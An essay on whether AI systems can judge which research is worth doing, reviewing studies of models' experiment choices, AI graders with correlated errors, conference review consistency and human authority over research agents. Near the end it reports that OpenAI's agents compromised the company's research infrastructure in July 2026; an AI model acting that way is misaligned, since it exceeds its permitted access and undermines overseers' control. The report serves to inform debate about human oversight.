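Deciding in advance which experiments are worth running is often called research taste. It is hard to measure because a researcher who picks one experiment out of five rarely learns what the other four would have shown.

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by running every proposed experiment, including those ranked last. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language technology. For every paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each experiment, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, stated the probability that the result would meet it, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Another AI agent carried out the experiments, and three AI auditors graded them.

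The auditors and two AI novelty judges considered 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers did not find obvious. Many proposals were predictable, with 44% matching an experiment on lists of follow-ups that the models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models wrote the same experiment first in all eight of their runs. The AI reviewers of *Nature* papers also repeated each other, so this may be a general tendency.

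The experiment that the models ranked first out of five was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was 3 percentage points more often than the experiment they wrote down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of runs. The models may have thought of their best idea first, but there is no good evidence that ranking the five afterwards improved the choice.

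The models' forecasts had a similar weakness. Their average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from predicting the typical pass rate for every experiment. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, did almost exactly as well. Searching the literature and designing the experiments gave the models no measurable advantage in predicting the results.

How often a model's proposed experiments pass is a poor measure of its research taste, because the model sets its own threshold for passing. For one paper, four runs tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. All four found evidence that they do, but the three runs that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, while the one that had set it at 8 failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than the other models and passed them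 less often, but they proposed two thirds of the experiments that were both ambitious and unexpected.

Kanke's study has no human comparison. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using mistakes that senior researchers corrected while supervising AI agents on 26 projects. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three sets of programming problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and had the agent look for suitable tasks. A later inspection found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, a fault that would also have affected a larger model.

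Sun and colleagues turned 248 of these corrections into a test. An AI system sees the project's files from before the correction and chooses between the agent's plan and the corrected one. Guessing would be right half the time. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra chose the corrected plan in 59.5% of cases, and four other models did so in 29.2% to 38.9%. The best result for any model at any setting was Astra's 63.5%. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, with an AI assistant to help them read the files.

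All five models did better when they saw only the two plans, without the project files, which contain the original agent's explanations as well as its data. Their average rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. In the programming example, a progress note contained an unverified claim that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Claude Opus 5 accepted the claim and chose the larger model. When asked to reconsider, it questioned the scoring program and switched to the right plan, but it switched back when asked again.

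The low scores don't mean that AI agents usually choose badly, because Sun and colleagues kept only cases on which the models' answers had varied. This excluded corrections that every model recognized and those that every model missed. They didn't use the people's answers to select cases, so the gap between people and models could be larger or smaller on ordinary decisions. An AI system with access to each project's full history also wrote out the corrected plans. Since the researchers had stopped the original plans, nobody can be sure that all those plans would have failed.

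An agent's taste matters more when it runs a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's models, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

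The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave the first paper 3 out of 4 for originality, and each paper 2 out of 4 for significance. They mainly objected that the choice of data and experiments had no clear rationale and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the negative results as conclusive. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished both projects with more than half of its budget for Anthropic's models unspent.

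Kirgis and colleagues had told the agent to get AI reviews of its drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent usually responded by adding a caveat to the paper and continuing with the same approach. A person supervising the truthfulness team might see the same pattern. An AI reviewer could point out that the model declined half of the questions, and an agent could then add a sentence saying so, when the project needed a different measure and a new experiment.

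These are only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. Still, these two case studies are the clearest sign that an AI system can have good criticism available and fail to respond to it well.

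### What counts as the right answer

All of these studies need an answer key, and most of the keys are somebody's judgment. Suppose an expert sorts 100 papers into important and unimportant ones and gets 80 right. Measured against the expert's answers, an AI system that was right about all 100 would score 80%, while one that copied the expert's opinions, mistakes included, would score 100%. We couldn't tell from the scores alone which system understands importance better. Committees of human experts disagree often enough to make this a practical problem.

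An answer key made of human opinions can also fail to credit good answers that no human gave. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 papers on computer architecture, treats human reviews as the gold standard, although it acknowledges that they are subjective and vary between reviewers. It counts how many of the human comments an AI reviewer also made, so a sound criticism that no human raised doesn't add to the count. In the *Nature* study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart.

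In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the references and general direction of 152 papers that ICLR had chosen for oral presentation. They scored the agent's ideas from 0 to 1 by how many elements of the published idea they contained. Its best idea for each paper averaged 0.29. The average was higher, at 0.36, when the agent received the published idea and had to plan the experiments.

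These scores mean that the agent would have done something different from the human authors, but not necessarily something worse. Scientists who read the same papers often pursue different ideas, so judging how low 0.29 is would require scoring one human team against another. The study's more telling finding is that 78.4% of the agent's ideas mostly combined pieces of the papers it had read. When people checked a sample of 20, this was true of 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones.

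Using AI systems as graders avoids the cost of experts, but the grader and the system being graded may share preferences. In Kanke's study, the models, the judges and the auditors all ranked obvious follow-up experiments higher. A model's ranking also agreed more closely with judges from its own company than with other judges. When a model's first choice matches the auditors' favorite, the match may reflect the quality of the experiment or just a shared preference for that kind of experiment. GPT-5.5's unanimous preference for the AI-written reviews at Harvard raises the same doubt, since the human editors were less one-sided.

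Kanke's auditors agreed fairly well about an experiment's value (kappa was 0.56 to 0.69, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) but poorly about whether it had been carried out as planned (0.09 to 0.32), which sounds like the easier question. This is probably partly because nearly all the experiments passed on that point, and kappa can be low in such cases even if the graders usually give the same answer.

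People can test some of these graders directly. Kanke had another AI model insert a defect into copies of ten completed experiments, and the auditors' majority vote caught eight of the ten without flagging any of the originals. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one of the researchers checked 132 decisions by a panel of AI graders about whether a review had found a planted error, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought the reviewer had missed. The check covered only one paper, and nobody checked the panel's less reliable decisions about false alarms.

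Both checks work because somebody knows where the error is. Planting a lack of importance in a paper is much harder, so graders of research value have no comparable test. Kanke cites several studies that give reason for caution. In one, AI judges matched experts' preferences between research proposals little better than chance. In another, models asked whether a proposal was sound were strongly biased toward approving it, much like the automated reviewer that accepted half of ICLR's rejected papers.

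A grader can learn more from completed research than from a proposal. Kanke also describes a study in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out ideas from both groups, the AI ideas' advantage disappeared. Graders still have to judge an experiment's value after it has been run. Kanke's auditors saw the results before they graded, and they favored experiments that had passed their thresholds, mostly because these gave clearer evidence.

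Kanke proposes giving AI agents and human researchers the same budget and letting them decide which of their own experiments to pay for. Their choices would then have consequences, and the human researchers would provide the missing comparison. The results would still need graders, preferably people who didn't know which experiments an AI system had chosen.

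## Whether evaluative judgment will remain a human role

If AI agents beat human researchers in the contest that Kanke proposes, readers could still disagree about whether researchers should keep choosing experiments. One might conclude that they should stop. Another might want them to continue because they notice things that agents miss. A third might think that people should decide what science investigates even if they choose badly. Repeating the contest wouldn't settle this disagreement, because all three readers accept the result.

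### Skill, added value and authority

People who expect judgment to remain a human role may be making any of these claims:

- Skill: people judge research better than machines do, and will go on doing so.
- Added value: people's judgment is worth its cost even when machines judge as well or better.
- Authority: people should have the final say however well machines judge.

Evidence that an AI reviewer is more skilled than a human reviewer often doesn't show whether the human still adds anything. If a journal receives 100 papers, each with a serious flaw, and the AI misses 20 of the flaws while the human misses 30, the human is less skilled. If their misses are unrelated, the human will still catch about 14 of the 20 flaws the AI missed, and only about 6 will get past both. But if the human misses the same 20 flaws and 10 more, the human adds nothing, even though both reviewers' scores are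 the same as before.

A human reviewer could also be more skilled than the AI system and still add little. If the human missed only 15 flaws, all of them among the 20 the AI system missed, the journal would be paying for at least 100 human reviews to catch five more flaws.

A person can have the authority to make a decision without having the skill to predict its outcome. For example, a patient can refuse an operation even when the surgeon is better at predicting how it will turn out. The patient's right to refuse does not depend on medical skill, so showing that surgeons are usually right would not take it away.

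Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, expect algorithms to make political forecasts much more accurate. But they doubt that people will hand control of this forecasting to algorithms soon, and they don't think people should.

### Two committees, one set of papers

The skill claim is easiest to believe when we imagine an excellent human judge. Conferences have to rely on ordinary ones, and NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent they are. In 2014, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who had chaired the program that year, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

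| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, close to the two chairs' predictions of 25% and 20%. But the disagreement was much larger as a share of acceptances. The committees made 87 acceptances between them, and in 43 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. If the second committee had picked papers at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%, it would have rejected about three quarters of the first committee's choices. So the reviewers did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

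*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a larger 2021 repeat of the experiment. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. The conference had grown enormously between the two experiments, but this doesn't seem to have made its decisions much more arbitrary.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into parts:

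y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

Here f_i is the quality that reviewers of paper i agree on, b_j is how generous reviewer j is with all papers, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After correction for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Some of that variation is error, but some may reflect different expertise, or the different weights that Kuhn thought reasonable scientists give to shared criteria.

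Consistent reviewers could still be wrong, since two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly. Seven years after the review, Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

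Reviewers had also answered a separate question about each paper's likely impact. For accepted papers, those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, while the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers both make reviewers confident and attract readers later, in which case the confidence scores predicted citations because they unintentionally reflected clarity.

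The near-zero correlation understates how well reviewers judge papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes it to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, which all scored fairly well. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player but poorly predicts which professional will score the most points. Reviewers may be able to tell strong papers from weak ones but not to rank the strong ones.

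These experiments compared people with other people, so they can't show that machines judge better. But they make the skill claim easier to refute, because an AI system could be quite unreliable and still be as consistent as a conference committee.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts with machines for much longer, using formulas simple enough to calculate by hand. A formula might predict a student's grades from a fixed weighted sum of earlier grades and test scores, while a counselor predicts them from an impression of the same file. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he covered twenty, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations.

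Meehl required a fair contest between experts and formulas to give both the same information and to test the formula on new cases, because a formula can fit the cases it was built from by chance. Under these rules, the formulas almost always tied with the experts or beat them, as Mellers and colleagues recount. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

Later research mostly supported Meehl. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of mechanical prediction. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* describes this as prediction that anyone can reproduce without expert interpretation, though inspecting the formula can't show whether the prediction will come true. Mellers and colleagues report that formulas had a small but consistent advantage across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, with a Cohen's d of 0.12. If accuracy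 followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen formula would beat a randomly chosen expert about 53 times in 100.

So the formulas' advantage was mainly that they cost less. It is hard to show that an expert adds value when simple arithmetic is slightly more accurate and much cheaper.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* cites some contrary evidence from more recent research, in which simple rules of thumb, proposed as models of how people think, sometimes beat statistical models. It also calls the comparisons hard to interpret, because reviews combine findings from fields as different as finance and medicine.

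The formulas may have done better because they were consistent, not because they contained more knowledge. A formula weighs a test score the same way in every case, which a tired expert may not do. Mellers and colleagues found something similar in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together all improved accuracy, and more than half of the improvement came from reducing noise, meaning random variation in the forecasts.

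Meehl's result is harder to apply to judgments of research. Researchers can build a formula to predict parole violations because many prisoners are paroled and each one either violates parole or doesn't. Mellers and colleagues explain why this fails for a question like how the Syrian civil war will affect Syria's neighbors, since that war happens only once and earlier wars differ from it in many ways. An original scientific result has the same problem. Even in the SCORE project, where outcomes were available, experts predicted which claims would replicate and the automated systems could not. Those systems were early, so this doesn't show that people will remain better at it.

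Several scholars have proposed having people choose which factors matter and using a formula to combine them. This would preserve a role for judgment, although one person could choose the factors for thousands of cases.

### Importance takes years to show

One argument for the skill claim is that machines lack the right kind of experience:

1. To learn to judge importance, a machine needs many examples of results whose importance is known.
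2. A result's importance can take decades to show, and even then people see it through unreliable signs such as citations.
3. So machines will have too few good examples to learn from, and people will judge importance better.

The premises are plausible, but they apply to people too. If delayed and noisy feedback prevents learning, we should expect people and models alike to be bad at judging importance. A reviewer who recommends rejecting a paper seldom learns whether that was a mistake, and the NeurIPS scores suggest that reviewers haven't learned to pick out the most influential of the good papers. People also have fewer examples to learn from. Few could read more than several thousand papers in a career, while the model judge that Tong's team trained on citations had 720,341 pairs.

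People learn from explanations as well as from outcomes. A student whose supervisor explains why an old experiment changed the field may need only one example. But language models have read many such explanations and may learn from them too.

Machines can also practice on questions that may be settled within weeks, such as whether a claim will replicate or whether an experiment will pass its threshold. Even a forecast about the distant future can produce some early feedback. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which the forecasters whose answers were closest to the group's average often proved the most accurate. A trainer could therefore reward a model for being close to the experts' average without waiting decades for the outcome.

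Training a judge to agree with experts works best when the experts are right on average. Suppose 90 of 100 astronomers in 1543 think Copernicus's model is useless and 10 think it is promising. A judge trained to agree with the group would learn to dismiss the model and would get a high score for it. This method might produce a judge that is good at assessing ordinary papers but bad at assessing the rare ones where the field's opinion is wrong. People make this mistake too, but the ten astronomers who disagree can keep working on the idea.

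The argument is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions of importance from any source. It would support the skill claim only if people had some way of learning to judge importance that machines lack. Researchers could look for one now by asking people and machines to rank papers from 2010 using only what was known then, although they would need a model that had not been trained on later information.

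### The right question depends on what people want

In Kimball's cases, the geneticist and the researcher on the phone got correct answers to the wrong problems because nobody had found out what they wanted to know. This suggests an argument that doesn't depend on training data. The right question depends on what somebody wants to know or do, and only people have the wants that research is supposed to serve. So people will have to judge whether a result answers the right question.

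But people may not have to judge every result. The hospital could write down once that it wants its staff to have fewer false beliefs, especially about drug doses, and an AI system could then use that statement to judge every new paper on truthfulness. Where the statement doesn't settle a question, the system might infer what the hospital wants from its past decisions.

Both methods work poorly when a result raises a possibility nobody had considered. A statement written before the truthfulness experiment probably wouldn't have mentioned models that decline to answer. Past decisions wouldn't help if every model the hospital had bought answered every question. The hospital's managers might not have had an opinion about declined questions until they read that the model had declined 250 of them.

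An AI system could handle this by, for example, reporting that the training halves the number of both falsehoods and true answers, and asking whether the hospital accepts that tradeoff. People would still decide what the right question is, but they might spend an hour a month on it. This is a lasting role for human judgment, but it probably would not employ many reviewers.

People also want different things. The hospital wants fewer mistakes, its patients may want faster answers, and the company selling the model wants to sell it. An AI system that predicted all of these wants perfectly would still need some way of deciding whose should count, which is a question of authority rather than prediction. Even when only one person's wants matter, that person may want to be asked, just as customers would still expect a waiter to take their order if he could predict it every time.

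### Judges that make the same mistakes

The value of adding a judge depends on whether different judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for AI judges by giving nine models from seven companies the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a man is playing an instrument" follows from "a man is playing a guitar." A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

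A panel's effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If the judges always make the same errors, φ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could never count as more than about 2.6.

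The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculated that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

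Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. The two most similar models in the panel were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten openly available models, but the ten were still equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training made more similar errors than two different models usually did.

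Neither study tested judgments of research, and Kohli's models are old. But Kim and colleagues also found much more overlap among AI reviewers than among human reviewers of the same papers.

The case for human reviewers also depends on people making more varied mistakes than machines do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favors people because the answer key is the majority opinion of people like them. If 80 of the 100 labelers made the same mistake, the key would record it as the right answer and count the other 20 as wrong. Mistakes that most people share are therefore hidden, while the key can still reveal those that machines share. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, the nine AI judges still counted as only 1.99 independent votes, so the finding about machines is better supported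 than the comparison with people.

The NeurIPS experiments suggest another objection, that opinions may vary because people are unreliable. An editor gains nothing from a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system at random. But an editor can reduce random error by averaging more opinions, which would not correct an error that every judge makes. In simulations by Cortes and Lawrence, adding reviewers made a conference's decisions more consistent, although each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

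They also argue that if reviewers are going to make errors, inconsistent errors may be better. Suppose a good but unusual paper goes to four journals and has an even chance of rejection at each. If the journals judge independently, all four will reject it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI reviewer, that rises to 50%. However, independent judgment also helps bad papers. One with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal will get into at least one of the four 59% of the time if the journals judge independently, and 20% of the time if they share a reviewer.

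Kohli's formula gives a rough idea of what a person could add to a panel of AI judges. A tenth AI judge with the usual correlation would raise the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 2.21. An equally accurate person whose errors were independent of the models' errors could raise it to as much as 3.18, if the editor gave that person's opinion enough weight. A real reviewer's contribution will fall between the two. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and AI systems would reduce the shared error enough.

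In forecasting, systems that combine human and machine forecasts have a good record. Mellers and colleagues describe a system that combined people's forecasts of vaccine and treatment trials with a statistical model and outperformed the model alone. For six US presidential elections, a combination of experts, polls, models and betting markets was more accurate than any of them alone. These results support the view that people add value, but the machines were much simpler than current AI systems. Someone would still have to show that people improve on what current systems do alone, at a price journals can afford.

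### Somebody has to answer for the verdict

The arguments so far would all lose force if machines became accurate enough and made sufficiently varied mistakes. An argument from accountability is meant to survive even that:

1. Verdicts on research affect people's careers, their medical treatment and how governments spend money.
2. Someone should answer for such a verdict by explaining it, reconsidering it when challenged and accepting blame if it was careless.
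3. Software can't accept blame.
4. So a person should make the decision.

Akhil Bhardwaj, of the University of Bath School of Management, made a case of this kind in a February 2026 essay for Times Higher Education. He asks who would be answerable if a bot's output decided whether a manuscript was accepted, and lists the editor, the publisher, the company that sold the software and the past reviewers whose writing trained it. He argues that everyone involved can disclaim a judgment that has no clear owner. He also thinks a peer has a stake in the field. A human reviewer can be embarrassed to be wrong, care whether a finding is true, and be persuaded by an author's reply.

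The step from the first three premises to the conclusion is weak, because people often answer for work they did not do. A company director is responsible for accounts that someone else added up. An editor could rely entirely on an AI review and still sign the decision, hear appeals and resign if the journal published nonsense. Human review doesn't guarantee accountability either. The NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and an author whose paper went to the less favorable committee had nobody to hold responsible.

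Bhardwaj's concern about persuasion also needs some adjustment, because authors can argue with a chatbot, and it often changes its answer. But it may do so for no good reason, as when Claude Opus 5 went back and forth between two plans in the study by Sun and colleagues. An author who persuaded such a reviewer would learn little about whether the paper was right. A more stable model might not have this fault, so the objection applies to current systems and not to AI review in principle.

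An editor can't answer for a verdict without being able to tell when it is wrong. Someone who signs 500 AI decisions a week without reading the papers has accepted the blame for those decisions but can't explain or reconsider any of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira raise a similar problem for authors. Publishing assumes that the author has checked the work and answers for it, but a researcher whose agents produce more than anyone can read hasn't checked it all. Accountability therefore requires people with the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine, even if they seldom need to.

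Schaffner and Torgler (2026) argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that accountable judgment will remain scarce as AI makes papers abundant. They concede that AI can also write critiques and plausible defenses of a decision, so a good explanation doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision. They propose keeping records during the research, including rejected alternatives and cases where a person overruled the AI. These records would help an outsider see whether an editor ever used the power to disagree.

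Times Higher Education reports that Gary King, after finding AI reviews better than human ones, raised a different worry about authority, asking, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" This concern could apply even if the AI reviewer were very accurate. If most journals used models from two companies, a change in how either company trained its model could change the standards of many fields at once, without any vote by scientists. The companies also publish research and sell products that other researchers evaluate, so their models could review papers in which the companies have a stake. The truthfulness team's paper, for example, might be about a competitor's model.

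Science has never been free of concentrated power, and Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion could suppress good work for a time. Journals could reduce their dependence on model suppliers by running openly available models and writing their own instructions. But different models tend to share errors, so switching suppliers may change who is in control without making the judgments more varied. King and his coauthor Steven Worthington also warn that AI reviews may push papers toward conventional arguments and conclusions.

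Despite these worries, they suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. The author would submit the paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's official instructions, and a reply to that review. The editor could run another AI review with private instructions, call in a human reviewer if necessary, and then decide. This plan gives up the skill claim and most of the value human reviewers add, but a person still makes the final decision. Whether that is enough depends partly on how the editor learned to judge papers.

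### Learning to judge without doing the work

Most senior researchers spent years cleaning data, fixing code and running experiments that failed. If people learn to judge research by doing this work, and agents take it over, the next generation may judge less well. People could then have the authority to decide without the ability to use it properly. This is a reason to expect the human role to weaken, even if the other arguments for a lasting human role are right.

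AI agents are taking on more research work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI estimates that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Fewer researchers were attending the office hours that some teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help had also declined. OpenAI presents this as time saved, and it probably is, but a junior researcher who gets a fix from an agent may not hear an experienced colleague explain what usually goes wrong.

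None of this measures a loss of skill. Gusev and Bernal Neira raise the question of how people should learn a field when machines do much of its work, and leave it open. The closest experimental evidence is the 2024 reproduction study by Brodeur's team, in which researchers with an AI assistant found fewer major coding errors than those without one. That effect appeared within seven hours, so it may reflect less careful reading that day. The study can't show how five years of working this way would affect someone's skill.

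There are also reasons to doubt that doing the work teaches judgment. Meehl's clinicians had plenty of experience, and simple formulas still matched or beat them. According to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, many practitioners don't think their decisions could be better. People can't learn from a mistake if nobody tells them about it.

By contrast, the volunteers in the forecasting tournaments got quick feedback on their predictions. Mellers and colleagues report that a short online course in reasoning about probability made them 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers, without years of work in diplomacy or intelligence. Students could practice judging research similarly, by predicting the results of experiments that agents run and finding out the next day. They might learn faster this way than by the old method, since an agent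 could run more experiments in a month than a student could in a year.

Such training would probably be better for some judgments than others. In one of the projects that Sun and colleagues studied, the senior researcher suspected that a model's zero score was not due to its size, and the cause turned out to be a broken scoring program. Someone who had never debugged a scoring program might not have thought of it. A useful experiment would randomly assign new doctoral students either to do their own coding and analysis or to supervise agents. After two years, both groups would look for planted faults and choose between experiments without AI help.

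Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that institutions change over years while models improve over months, so newer agents will have replaced today's by the time a curriculum designed around today's agents reaches students. The results of a two-year experiment starting now would also come late, after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

### What AI companies let agents decide

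AI companies have the best access to research agents and strong reasons to use them, so what they still leave to people is informative. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks of agents inside four leading AI companies. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of them depended on agents to choose what to study or how to spend money. Such an assessment could miss informal reliance, but the finding is consistent with what OpenAI says about itself.

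OpenAI states that people still choose what its research focuses on, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide when to expand, halt or release a system. It claims to have reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These are the company's own figures, and an AI system classified which tasks had succeeded.

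OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because planning takes fewer words than programming. If an agent wrote 10,000 lines of code for an experiment and one line recommending that the company abandon it, the recommendation would barely affect the total, however important it was.

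The division of labor at these companies is compatible with all three claims about human judgment. Managers may set the agenda because they are better at it, because they catch some of the agents' mistakes, or because they don't want to give up control. OpenAI's plans suggest that control is at least part of the reason. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision, and it says the decision to proceed further should depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. It does not say whether the system would choose its own research questions.

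In July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system, which it later restored with more restrictions, and paused some training of its latest models. An agent might have given good advice about whether to take these steps, but few people would want it to make the decision, since the agents' own behavior was the problem. The argument for human authority in such a case doesn't depend on people having better judgment in general.

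People can have formal authority and still have little influence over what happens. Suppose an agent considers 100 possible experiments, discards 97 and gives its manager a page on each of the other three. The manager picks one, and the company can truthfully report that a person chose the experiment. But the manager never had a chance to judge the 97 discarded ideas, which may have included the best one.
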